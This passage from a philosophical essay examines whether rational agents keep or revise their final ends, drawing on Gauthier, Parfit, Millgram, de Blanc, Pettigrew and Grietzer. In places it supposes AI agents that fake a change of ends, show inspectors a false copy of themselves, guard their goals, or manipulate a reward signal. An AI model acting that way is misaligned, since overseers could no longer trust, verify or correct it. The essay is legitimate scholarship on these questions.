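An agent may also do better by pretending to change than by changing. Parfit pointed out that it would be best to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage it. Whether they are depends on how much effort it takes to become good at deceiving. Suppose half the population is constrained, and one straightforward agent takes acting lessons that raise its chance of fooling them from 0.3 to 0.6. Its expected payoff rises from 1.6 to 2.2. If taking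 the lessons reduces its payoff by 0.4, it is left with 1.8, still more than the 1.75 it would get by becoming constrained. If many agents took lessons, constrained agents would have to be more suspicious, and would then fail to recognise each other more often.

Greater intelligence could help agents both deceive and detect deception, so it doesn't settle whether deception will be worthwhile. Bostrom suggests that artificial agents could enforce deals by changing their own ends and letting others verify the change. That would favour actually changing ends over pretending to, provided an agent couldn't show its inspectors a false copy of itself.

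Parfit's main objection is that a disposition can be useful to have and still lead to irrational acts. Gauthier had answered the robber case by saying that the drugged man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Beating the children now achieves nothing, but Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational because it results from an advantageous disposition.

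In another of Parfit's cases, two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. The first, who hopes to enslave the second, has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The second protects his freedom by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition once they have learned that acquiring it made their lives worse. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had once saved the second man's life, so acquiring the disposition had been good for him, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse and die.

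Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting. The man could then hand over the coconut. But this change would also let people break any promise they could break quickly and in secret, and Gauthier's theory was supposed to rule that out.

Gauthier also gave a more general defense of his view. According to MacIntosh (2022), he held that the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it. An early version of this argument started from the standard theory that rational acts are those expected to be best for the agent. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it implies we should believe the rival. Parfit adds that even if believing a theory would benefit us, this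 is no evidence that it is true.

These objections succeed against Gauthier but largely fail against MacIntosh's proposal. Suppose the man on the island changes his preferences and would now rather die than give in to a threat. Keeping the coconut then serves his ends, so an instrumentalist has no grounds for calling it irrational, even with the rescuers in sight. His preferences also pass MacIntosh's test, because they serve his determination never to give in better than any others would. Most people would still think he was making a terrible mistake, but if he is, the mistake lies in what he has come to want, which an instrumentalist has no way to criticise.

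It's less clear that agents can change what they want whenever doing so would benefit them. The toxin puzzle shows that people can't always form a useful intention, and a useful desire may be no easier to acquire. Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as ways to acquire dispositions that one thinks it irrational to act on, but both have disadvantages. MacIntosh believes that agents can revise their preferences for practical reasons. A program that could rewrite its own utility function might change its ends directly, while a person would probably need years of practice and friends who support the change.

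### Which agents would leave themselves as they are?

An agent has most reason to keep its ends if they concern the future of the world and nobody else's behaviour depends on what they are. The second condition might hold because the agent is alone, because others can't tell what its ends are, or because it is too powerful to need their help or fear their threats. An agent with stable ends can still change its conduct. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and treats people well while this helps. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

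A straightforward maximiser that others can read isn't reflectively stable if it expects to face threats, offers like the billionaire's, or dilemmas with enough constrained partners, because it would choose to become another sort of agent. If it took on a constrained disposition but kept its old preferences, it wouldn't be stable for long, because it would want to drop the disposition as soon as its partner had acted. If it could do so, it would also be dynamically inconsistent, because it would fail to carry out its plan to cooperate.

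An agent that has changed its preferences in the way MacIntosh recommends can carry out that plan and has no wish to change back, and this could remain true after its circumstances change. Suppose the gardener came to value keeping its agreements for their own sake, because neighbours who could tell what it valued would not otherwise lend it land. Years later it is strong enough to take the land. Its original ends would favour taking it, but the gardener no longer judges by those ends alone. If it had foreseen this at the start, it would have preferred to value keeping its agreements only until it grew strong. Neighbours who could see that the new end was temporary might have refused to lend. So how long the new end lasts would depend partly on how far ahead the neighbours looked when they lent the land.

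## Can final ends be corrected by reasoning, and what happens to an agent that cannot do it?

The gardener changed its ends only when its existing ends recommended the change. People also seem to change their ends because they decide they were wrong about what is worth wanting. An instrumentalist has to say either that they don't reach this conclusion by reasoning, or that they have discovered something about means rather than ends.

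Suppose Ruth leaves the navy at forty with a pension and wants a good life. She could buy a cottage, train as a teacher, or sail round the world. She knows how to do any of these, but she doesn't know which would be a good life.

### Working out what an end amounts to

Aristotle seems to leave Ruth with nothing to deliberate about. One translation titles his chapter on deliberation *We deliberate on what we can do—not on ends, but means*. In his example, a doctor deliberates only about how to heal, not about whether to. Aurel Kolnai reversed the heading in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). Once the doctor has settled on healing, finding a treatment looks like a factual question for medicine. The practical question is whether to aim at a cure when it would put the patient through a year of pain. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai the view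 that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) thought that Aristotle's phrase, literally "what is toward the end", covers more than the English word "means". A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm because it causes warmth. Other things are toward an end because having them counts as achieving all or part of it. If Ruth's good life includes evenings with friends, the evenings are part of that life rather than a cause of it. Wiggins thought that when an end is as vague as a good life or an interesting holiday, the main difficulty is finding a description of it that is worth acting on and possible to achieve. He took this to be partly an intellectual problem. On his reading of Aristotle, we wish for things because we think them good, not the other way around.

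Richardson (1994) developed this idea into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. To specify an end is to add detail to it, such as where, when, how or with whom, so that any way of achieving the more detailed end also achieves the original. An end can usually be specified in many ways, and Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defends choosing among them by "fit", meaning how well each goes with the person's other ends. Suppose Ruth wants independence but also wants to care for her mother, who can no longer live alone. Ruth can take her mother in if she specifies independence as not taking orders, but not if she specifies it as having her own front door. Not taking orders therefore fits her other ends better, and she can reach that specification without measuring independence and her mother's care in a common unit.

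David Schmidtz described another way to acquire new ends. Someone may want a career before she wants any particular one. She achieves this end by adopting another, such as being a good surgeon, which she then pursues for its own sake. Schmidtz calls the first kind of end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery. Once Ruth has settled on teaching, her wish to find an occupation is satisfied, and she needn't think of it when she prepares a lesson.

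### Is Ruth only looking for parts?

A Humean can accept nearly all of this. A part of something can be a means to it, as one measure is to a sonata. On this view, Ruth has a single final end, a good life, and is looking for its parts. Williams counted this sort of thinking as deliberation from existing motivations. Schmidtz's case suits the Humean even better, because in it Ruth acquires one end as a means to another.

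This reply needs something to make one answer right and another wrong. A pianist who leaves out a measure can check the score, but Ruth has no score for her life. The Humean will say that her own wants take its place. If the thought of evenings with friends pleases her and the thought of a solitary voyage doesn't, friends belong in her good life and the voyage doesn't. Her wants are probably enough for choosing a holiday. It also isn't a problem if they don't decide between teaching and building boats, since most people would agree that she may then pick either.

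The reply is less convincing when Ruth changes her mind. Suppose she had always understood independence as living alone, and wanted it for its own sake. After thinking about her mother, she decides that she really cared about not taking orders. Her new end allows something the old one ruled out, so she has revised the end and not merely specified it. A Humean could say that her love for her mother was simply stronger. But Ruth doesn't feel that she has sacrificed anything. She thinks she had misunderstood what was good about independence.

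The Humean can then say that living alone was never a final end, only a means to not taking orders. That will often be true, but the Humean can suppose a deeper end each time reflection leads Ruth to give up something she took to be a final end, until the only final end left is a good life. Reasoning then never gives her grounds to reject her final end, but only because that end rules out almost nothing. Every dispute about how to live would count as a dispute about means. Instrumentalism survives in this form, but its opponents could accept most of it.

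Checking whether ends fit together also has limits. Ruth can use it to revise one end in light of others, but the ends of Gibbard's Caligula already fit together perfectly, so Richardson's method gives him nothing to correct. Someone who began with mostly cruel ends might even use the method to discard their last kind end because it doesn't fit the rest.

### Learning from experience what matters

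If the right answers come only from what Ruth already wants, she should in principle be able to find them by reflecting at home. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that people learn what matters from experience. Ruth helps at the village school one morning and finds it worth doing. After finding the same in each of the next two weeks, she concludes that teaching children is worth doing. She is reasoning by induction, from particular cases to a general conclusion, but both are about what is worth doing.

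In *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's book, Buckareff uses the example of a man who concludes from many good pints of Guinness that Guinness is worth drinking. Drawing on Gilbert Harman's work, Buckareff objects that the man may simply be predicting that he will enjoy the next pint. If he also wants an enjoyable beer, the prediction and the desire together explain why he orders one, and no special kind of reasoning is needed.

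Millgram agrees that this is sometimes all that happens. But the prediction is useless without a desire that matches it, and he thinks people entering an unfamiliar field don't yet have one. Ruth had never wanted to see a child suddenly understand fractions, because the idea had never occurred to her. Buckareff is not sure this answers the objection. The obvious Humean reply is that people have a general desire for enjoyment, which would match a prediction of enjoyment in any field.

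In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram instead treats attending to pleasure as a way of finding out which things are desirable in themselves. Suppose Ruth learns that her delight in the classroom came from a new medicine, which would have made her delight in anything. If enjoyment was all she wanted, the medicine is good news, but if she had taken her enjoyment as evidence that teaching was worthwhile, she has lost that evidence. Many people would react as though they had lost evidence.

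However, a Humean need not treat enjoyment as the end. Fehige ties what a person cares about to what would please her if she thought of it vividly, which can include things she has never thought about. On this account, Ruth's pleasure in the classroom was a sign of a desire she already had. Fehige also suggests asking what would please her in a cool hour, when she is sober and undisturbed, so he can discount the medicine as well.

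But experience also creates tastes. Suppose that the classroom noise appalled Ruth on her first day, and would have appalled her however vividly she had imagined it beforehand. After a year she loves it. Her pleasure can't be evidence of a desire she had at the start. People are disposed to come to love all sorts of things under the right treatment without wanting them now, so even if Ruth was disposed to come to love the classroom, it doesn't follow that she already wanted it. A Humean does better to admit that the year gave Ruth a new desire but deny that it gave her a reason to have it.

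### Birds, chemists and counters of sand

Millgram thinks agents who couldn't learn what matters would do badly in new surroundings. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he compares people with migrating birds. Winter comes every year, so a bird can manage with a desire to fly south that the season triggers. People move between specialised occupations, some of which didn't exist when they were born. A chemist, for example, may end up organising a factory floor. Natural selection couldn't have supplied the goals for that job, so somebody has to work them out. Millgram concludes that instrumentalism suits creatures about as simple as migrating birds.

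He gives his own career as an example. He became a philosopher to establish results that others could build on, and came to believe that philosophy has no such results. But he found that trying to establish them, and taking apart other people's attempts, greatly improved his understanding of the problems. He learned from this that the work was worth doing even without his original goal.

The argument gives good reason to think that people need ends that change with experience, but it doesn't yet show that the change has to come from reasoning. A creature whose wants simply drifted towards whatever had gone well might also cope with a factory floor. Millgram's best evidence that people do more than drift is that they can revise their ends with care, in a way that looks very much like handling evidence. He points out that someone can first try the parts of a plan most likely to disappoint her.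 Ruth might spend a week marking exercise books before she applies for a teaching post. She can also take a friend's word that the second year is better than the first, and withdraw her conclusion when she finds out about the medicine.

Whether an agent without this ability would fail also depends on its ends. A machine whose final end is to count the sand on Boracay gains nothing by learning what matters. If its end is to count sand anywhere, it can move to another beach and start again. Millgram's argument applies best to agents whose ends suit only one environment, like a bird that would fly south even in a winter with plenty to eat at home. It also applies to agents whose ends are too vague to guide them without further thought, such as Ruth.

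Millgram also argues that an agent needs practical induction to be unified. Someone who asks what to do assumes that there is one agent who could act on the answer, so she must be able to reconcile her conflicting concerns. Ruth wants quiet and she wants to teach, but neither desire determines how much of one she should give up for the other. Millgram holds that only practical induction can supply the judgements that connect such concerns, for instance that three noisy mornings a week are worth it and five are not. An agent with a complete utility function would already have these trade-offs settled and would not need practical induction to make them, but an agent with gaps in its preferences would need some way of filling them, and experience is a more promising guide than choosing at random.

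### Bored by one's own ends

Harry Frankfurt argued that people need final ends partly because life without them would be boring. Millgram replied in *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004) that final ends can become boring too. Ruth might find after five years that she has everything she wanted, the school, the friends and the cottage, and that it all bores her. Millgram suggests that interest directs people's attention to things worth exploring, and boredom prompts them to look elsewhere. An agent that could never be bored by its own ends would lack one of the signals that lead people to look for new ones.

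The Humean answer is that boredom, like pleasure, indicates desires the person already has. Elpidorou writes in *The Nature and Value of Boredom* that in boredom we become aware of a disconnect between our situation and our desires. Ruth may have wanted challenge all along and no longer find it at the school, or she may just have got used to what she has. Fehige mentions someone who has lived in a cosy flat for so long that the thought of it no longer pleases her. He proposes comparing how a person would feel about having something with how she would feel about not having it. If the thought of losing the school distresses Ruth, she still cares about it, even if it bores her.

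This handles many cases well. But suppose the thought of losing the school doesn't distress her, and no unsatisfied desire explains her boredom. A Humean can report that she has stopped caring, but can't tell her whether she was right to stop. Her boredom can't settle that by itself either. Yao observes in *Boredom and the Divided Mind* that people are often bored by what they know it would be best to do. A nurse watching a monitor through the night should not infer from her boredom that the patient doesn't matter. Elpidorou (2017), in *The good of boredom*, makes the more modest claim that passing boredom can help people to grow and to build or rebuild a meaningful life. Even then, to tell when to act on her boredom, a person has to ask whether what bores her is worth doing.

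Millgram's view of boredom also conflicts with the argument that agents will protect their ends. A gardener that might tire of gardens can expect to create fewer of them, so its present ends give it a reason to remove its capacity for boredom. Millgram would say that the gardener might need that capacity later, but judged by its present ends, it would need it only if boredom led to more gardens.

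### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Although the counter of sand could pursue its end on any beach, that end makes sense only as long as its picture of the world contains grains of sand. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its ends are stated. Suppose a machine uses classical physics, and its end is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, atoms are not basic in its new model and may not appear in it at all, so the machine can no longer tell how good any situation is. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis", and the machine can't plan until it resolves it.

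In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so it gives that place a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, and its utility function has no values for any of the five.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each place in the new model into places in the old one and use the old utilities. He looks for the translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. If the agent translates a place in the new model into the old one, predicts there what a move to the left will do, and translates the prediction back, it should get nearly the result that the new model gives. The same should hold when starting from the old model, for moves to the right, and for what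 the agent will see. A computer search for the best translation got stuck at several inferior ones, but the best of ten runs gave the matches in this table. The last column shows what the same translation would do for an agent that had wanted to stand one place short of the right end.

| New place | Matching old place | Utility if the end was the right end | Utility if the end was one place short |
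|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it had thought. The right end and the place three steps from the left end were the same place in the old model but are different in the new one, and the old utility function doesn't determine which of them the agent wanted. The agent should go to place 5 if its builders wanted it to guard a door at the right end, but stop at place 4 if its cable reaches only three steps from a socket at the left end. The translation can't take this into account, because it uses only the models' behavior and not the reason anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

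An instrumentalist could build in the method of translation before the agent is switched on. De Blanc suggests that programmers might state the end in one model and have the agent's utilities translated automatically into every other model it might adopt. The agent would then never have to reason about its end. But the programmers would have to foresee the kinds of model it might adopt, and de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The programmers could instead state the end in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

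People go through such crises too. Suppose Ruth had always thought that a good life meant carrying out God's plan for her, and she stops believing in God. She might conclude that what mattered in the plan was helping her neighbours, or obedience, or the sense of being looked after. She can't keep her old end, because nothing in the world as she now sees it would count as achieving it. An agent that guarded its ends against every revision would be in the same position, and refusing to reinterpret them would preserve them only if it also refused to learn.

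### Ends too complicated to write down

Bostrom argued that goals favourable to human beings are too complicated for programmers to write down reliably. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen replied that a machine would have to learn goals that complicated, and that learning them would involve reasoning about them. The machine would have to find the most coherent account of a great many examples and instructions, much as Richardson's deliberator looks for the best fit among her ends. Petersen added that a superintelligent machine would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about its own goals would naturally take in other people's and might turn out to be ethical.

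The first step is plausible. A machine given the task of giving Ruth a good life would face the same question she does, and no list of instructions would answer it. An instrumentalist can say instead that the machine has one fixed end, to do what its designers meant, and treats everything else as a question of fact. But what the designers meant may be as unsettled as what Ruth wants, and then the machine must do more than discover facts about the designers.

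The second step has the same gap as Smith's argument that ideal agents protect everyone's capacities. Even if the line between one agent's goals and another's is blurred, an agent can still care far more about its own. Petersen's argument also leaves out machines with simple goals. An agent whose only goal is to count grains of sand has little to work out about that goal, at least until its understanding of physics changes.

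### Reaching for a value one does not yet grasp

Petersen's machine has examples and instructions to interpret, but Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people who try to acquire a value they can hardly understand yet. Suppose Ruth takes a class in classical music. The symphonies put her to sleep, but she suspects she is missing something, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end. Chocolate isn't why she is taking the class, but she can't properly state her real reason, because only someone who already loved music could.

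Callard calls reasons like Ruth's "proleptic" because they anticipate a value. They appeal to something she can care about now, such as chocolate or a teacher's praise, and also point towards the value she hopes to grasp later. She counts as an aspirant because she regards her present reasons as inadequate. If she were content to take the class for the chocolate, she would have failed to learn what the class was for.

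Ruth may well begin, as a Humean will say, with a desire to enjoy whatever it is that music lovers enjoy, and take the class as a means to it. But she expects to find that this description of what she wants was crude, and she will judge her success by standards she doesn't have yet. Her starting desire doesn't contain those standards, just as the old model of the corridor didn't contain a fifth place. So Callard has described a way of changing one's ends that differs both from finding means and from a change that involves no reasoning, such as one caused by a blow to the head.

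It isn't clear what makes such a change an improvement. Recruits to a cult are also told that they will understand later, and some of them come to value things they couldn't see the point of at first. Ruth has better grounds for trusting her teacher if he has been right about other things, or if a few bars in the slow movement have already caught her attention. Boredom is a poor guide for her here, since she would have left during the first symphony if she had taken it as a reason to look elsewhere.

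### Choosing when one's values will change

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whose values a person should use when her own have changed or will change, a question that remains even if nobody can say which values are better. His character Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her as she is now. Police work offers little self-direction, which she would find frustrating, but if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

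Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of their past, present and future utilities. To see how the weights matter, ignore Aneri's past and suppose that her present self gives police work 4 and conservation 10. If she joins the police, her future self will give police work 11. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self:

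- Police: 4*w* + 11(1 − *w*) = 11 − 7*w*
- Conservation: 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10

With equal weights, police work scores 7.5 and she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if *w* is less than 1/7, which means her future self counts more than six times as much as her present one. The calculation assumes that a score of 10 means the same for both selves. Ordinary utility scales don't guarantee this, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the problem.

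Two of his other cases show why a person can't decide just by asking what she will be glad of later. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived after a three-month wait would face no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap it for any other. She would then be glad of her choice, but that seems a poor reason for making it. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that meets her present literary standards. She will regret either choice, because her standards will rise above what the novel achieves if she writes it and stay as they are if she doesn't.

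Weights can also make an agent dynamically inconsistent. If Ruth gives more weight to nearer selves, the weights shift as the years pass, and she may undo at fifty what she planned at forty. A trader who knew this could make money from her. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way does not show that she is irrational. Her evaluations have changed, and she need not treat her earlier and later selves as a single agent with one fixed set of preferences.

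Pettigrew's method helps Ruth live with changing ends, but she can't use it to work out which changes are corrections. Suppose that at twenty she wanted above all for people to fear her, and she now thinks this was a mistake. An average that includes her past gives that wish some weight unless she sets the weight to zero. She could do so because the wish is long gone, but then for the same reason she should also discard the good things she used to care about. To discard only that wish, she has to judge that it was not worth having. Pettigrew finds it implausibly strong to suppose that there is one true utility function for judging such things. Ruth may not need one, though, if she learned what was wrong with the wish from twenty years of living among people who feared her.

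## Is there practical reasoning that does not divide means from ends?

Ruth may have needed twenty years among people who feared her to see what was wrong with wanting to be feared. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle implies that she would also have had to become a better person, because he thinks only good people see clearly what is worth aiming at. If he is right, nobody with bad ends can be fully good at practical reasoning, though such a person can be very good at part of it.

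### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle calls the ability to do what leads to one's aim, whatever the aim is, cleverness. Vogler's swindler, who chooses his victims carefully, has plenty of it. Aristotle allows that a clever bad man deliberates correctly in a sense, since he gets what he set out to get, though what he gets is a great evil for himself.

Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires virtue as well as cleverness. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and wickedness deceives people about that premise. Pleasure and pain can stop a person from seeing what he ought to act for, though they don't make him misjudge the angles of a triangle. A swindler may do his accounts perfectly, but when he meets a lonely widow, he sees her loneliness only as a way to get at her savings. Reasoning more carefully won't help him, because his reasoning starts from that view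 of her.

Aristotle compares bad character to illness. Just as something can taste bitter to a sick man but not to a healthy one, what is good looks different to people of different character. An instrumentalist will answer that the swindler knows the widow is lonely and doesn't care, so he isn't failing to see anything. Doctors can also tell who is ill without relying on how things taste to different people. Aristotle makes the good man the measure of what is good, so he has no independent way to show the swindler that the good man is the healthy one.

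His account is more convincing about people who have changed. A man who loved his children may take up gambling, stop noticing that they are hungry, and be horrified when he recovers. The man's judgements before and after support the claim that gambling blinded him, whereas a lifelong swindler has made no judgements that would support a similar claim about him.

Aristotle also argues that practical wisdom is not a skill like spelling. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose, to test her class, is a better speller than one who does it by accident. But someone who is cruel on purpose has less practical wisdom than someone who is cruel by accident. He adds that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom depends on long experience of particular cases.

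All of this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly what Aristotle meant by cleverness. Aristotle agrees that cleverness can serve any aim, but he thinks reasoning well about what to do requires more than cleverness.

### Does Aristotle leave ends to character?

Aristotle denies that we deliberate about ends. He also says that virtue makes us aim at the right mark, while practical wisdom makes us take the right means. This can sound like Hume, with character supplying the ends and reason serving them.

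Wiggins avoided that conclusion by counting the specification of an end among the things we deliberate about. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, objects that if deliberating about what promotes an end includes deciding what the end is, Aristotle's distinction between the two disappears. She takes literally his claim that we do not deliberate about ends. For Aristotle, people deliberate only about what is in their power, as a general does about where to camp. Human ends are not in anyone's power, because they come from human nature, which includes language and political life. People can still think about these ends, and when Aristotle investigates happiness, he uses verbs such as "examine" and "search for", never the verb for deliberating.

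On this reading, people can grasp ends through reason but do not deliberate about them, which fits what Aristotle says about vice. Nobody chooses what is good for human beings, but a bad person can fail to grasp it. This reading assumes that nature gives human beings their ends, which few instrumentalists would accept.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that Aristotle can give virtue and practical wisdom different tasks while holding that each needs the other. In the same way, someone can say that one part of the brain regulates fear and another regulates hunger without implying that they work independently. The paper also argues that practical wisdom guides how people carry out their decisions as well as how they reach them.

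This helps with a puzzle Aristotle raises. Patients ask a doctor instead of studying medicine, so why should anyone acquire practical wisdom instead of asking a wise friend? Suppose a woman decides to offer money to her proud brother, who has lost his job. She still has to find the right words, judge whether to take him to lunch first, and respond when he refuses. Someone with only a friend's instruction to "offer him help" could easily bungle it.

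A surgeon needs the same kind of judgement, so this doesn't yet distinguish practical wisdom from medicine. The paper adds that the way a person acts can be part of what she does. A beginner who swings badly still hits a hole-in-one if the ball goes in. But a woman who perfectly imitates the sounds of Spanish without understanding them isn't speaking Spanish. In the same way, someone who gives his brother money only because a court ordered it does what a generous person might do, but he doesn't act generously.

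Aristotle says that making something has an end beyond itself, while good action is its own end. Suppose a sister wants her brother to have some money, but also wants to treat him generously. She can't treat him generously in an ungenerous way, so her end already limits the means she can use.

### Goods that only participants can get

MacIntyre described a similar structure in shared activities before he wrote about executives who change their standards at work. In *After Virtue* (1981) he defined a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as farming but not planting turnips. People who try to meet those standards gain goods that belong to the activity and, over time, extend their idea of what it is for.

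MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a clever child who doesn't want to learn. An adult offers the child candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the child wants only candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to value what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analysis and imagination. If he cheats then, he defeats only himself, because cheating can't give him those things.

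Candy is an external good, which the child could have got in other ways. The internal goods of chess come only from playing chess or very similar games, and MacIntyre thought that people without experience of a practice cannot judge its internal goods. This is why the adult begins with candy, as Ruth began her music class with chocolate.

An instrumentalist can correctly say that the child now has a new final end, playing chess well, and studies openings as a means to it. But the child had to play chess before he could understand that end. A planner that needed a full description of its end before choosing any means could not begin to pursue an end like this.

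MacIntyre argued that practices need virtues, since someone who won't accept honest criticism or treat others fairly will not learn much. But these virtues may not extend far beyond the practice, and he allowed that some practices might be evil. Safe-breakers, for example, could have standards of workmanship that only other safe-breakers appreciate.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

*After Orthogonality* (Grietzer, The Gradient, 2026) builds on MacIntyre's idea. Grietzer claims that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Instead, people fit their actions to practices, following the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A good friend, for instance, tries to deepen a friendship by acting as a friend, not by blackmail.

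Grietzer's main example is research mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Good mathematics can have many qualities, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear explanations, and a piece of work may have some and lack others. But Tao observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. The best work also builds on earlier achievements and opens the way to later ones.

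Grietzer thinks that mathematicians care about the larger story for its own sake, and that they take the fact that it keeps producing good theorems as evidence that they are right to. So in Grietzer's view it is a mistake to treat theorems as the end and a feel for the larger story as a means to more of them. People defend quantum physics in a similar way when they point to the technology that came from it, without meaning that the technology is all it is good for.

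The formula therefore depends on a causal condition. The most excellent things a mathematician can do *as a mathematician* must also be roughly the best at bringing about more excellent mathematics. If so, she rarely has to choose between doing good work now and helping the subject later. Grietzer admits that the condition holds only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics a hundred billion dollars on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would be the most useful mathematics he could do, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

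Grietzer argues against simply maximising the amount of good mathematics by whatever means work, partly because practitioners can be wrong. A scientist who spreads what he believes is true through published research lets other scientists test it, while one who spreads it by fraud and bribery relies entirely on his own opinion. Acting only through good work protects a practice from its members' mistakes about where it should go.

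Grietzer also doubts that there is a quantity for a maximiser to maximise. If Aristotle's work is the best philosophy anyone has done, should we fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece to produce more of it? To avoid that, we might discount repetition or count longer traditions for more, but Grietzer thinks any such formula would be arbitrary, and a philosopher trying to write a good book never needs one.

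### A rule for kindness

A person can do almost anything kindly or unkindly, so kindness, unlike mathematics, has no subject matter that limits what counts as practicing it. Grietzer therefore gives virtues a more explicit rule. An agent gives each act a limited score for how kind it is and a smaller limited score for how much kindness the agent can expect of its own later acts, then chooses the act with the highest total.

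Suppose Nadia volunteers at a hospital. An act can score up to 10 for its own kindness. Every 20 units of later kindness add one point, up to a maximum of 3. She has three options this afternoon:

| Act | Kindness now | Later kindness | Score for later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a lonely patient, then learn from a nurse how to comfort the dying | 7 | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| Stay with the patient until she is exhausted | 8 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
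| Get the head volunteer sacked with a false rumour and take over the job | 1 | 500 | 3 | 4 |

Nadia visits the patient and then learns from the nurse. She gives up a little kindness today because doing so makes a large difference later. The rumour would give her years of opportunities to be kind, but it ranks far below both other acts. If she added up all the kindness, the rumour would rank first, with 501 units against 67 and 28.

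The limit of 3 points explains the difference. If one act is more than 3 points kinder than another, no amount of later kindness can reverse the choice. But Nadia may sometimes be a bit brusque today to bring about more kindness later, because an act that scores 6 for its own kindness and 3 for later kindness beats one that scores 8 and 0.

The same limit makes her oddly willing to give up her ends. Suppose a rich man will pay for a patient's operation if Nadia takes a drug that makes her permanently indifferent to other people. Accepting is extremely kind but ends her kindness, so it scores 10 + 0. Refusing and sitting with the patient scores 6 + 3, so she accepts. An agent that maximised total kindness would refuse, because refusing yields 66 units and accepting yields 10. Nadia's choice may be admirable, but it shows that the rule gives an agent only a weak reason to keep its values when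 someone makes a good enough offer.

### Would such an agent last?

Grietzer's argument that these agents last is about the slow effects of success, not about offers. People and learning machines tend to repeat what has worked, and successful groups spread. This can change an agent's ends without anyone intending it.

Suppose a government wants to maximise democracy and sets up a secret police to find democracy's enemies. It gives the police more money whenever they report finding one. The police soon learn to find enemies everywhere, and become too powerful for the government to control. Each apparent success has strengthened an undemocratic institution. When a government instead promotes democracy democratically, by persuading voters and keeping courts open, its successes strengthen the habits it values.

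Grietzer thinks the same can happen inside a single agent. A machine that pursues a distant goal may develop internal routines that serve the goal at first but later work against it. If the machine's standard is kindness, that standard applies to each routine as well as to the whole machine, so the machine can reward a routine for working kindly and not only for its results.

This is a plausible advantage, but it depends on what the environment rewards. If a hospital promotes nurses for speed alone, and the rude ones are faster, the nurses will learn to be rude. Grietzer accepts a similar condition for training AI systems, which is that any ability trainers have to reward can be improved without losing kindness. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a kind manager must be able to keep getting better at the job without becoming less kind.

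The forum essay *Aligning to Virtues* adds that virtues help agents trust one another. It also claims that an agent strongly committed to honesty is harder to talk into a white lie than one that weighs consequences. One commenter replies that an AI committed to playing fair would be at a disadvantage against a rival that would do anything to win. Either could be right, because kind agents, like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, may do well only when there are enough of them and they can recognise each other.

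Success could also entrench other standards. People who promote revenge vengefully will often cause more of it, since their victims' families will want revenge too. Grietzer notes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves. So even if agents that follow the formula are unusually stable, they could still be cruel, which is compatible with Bostrom's view.

### Has the division gone?

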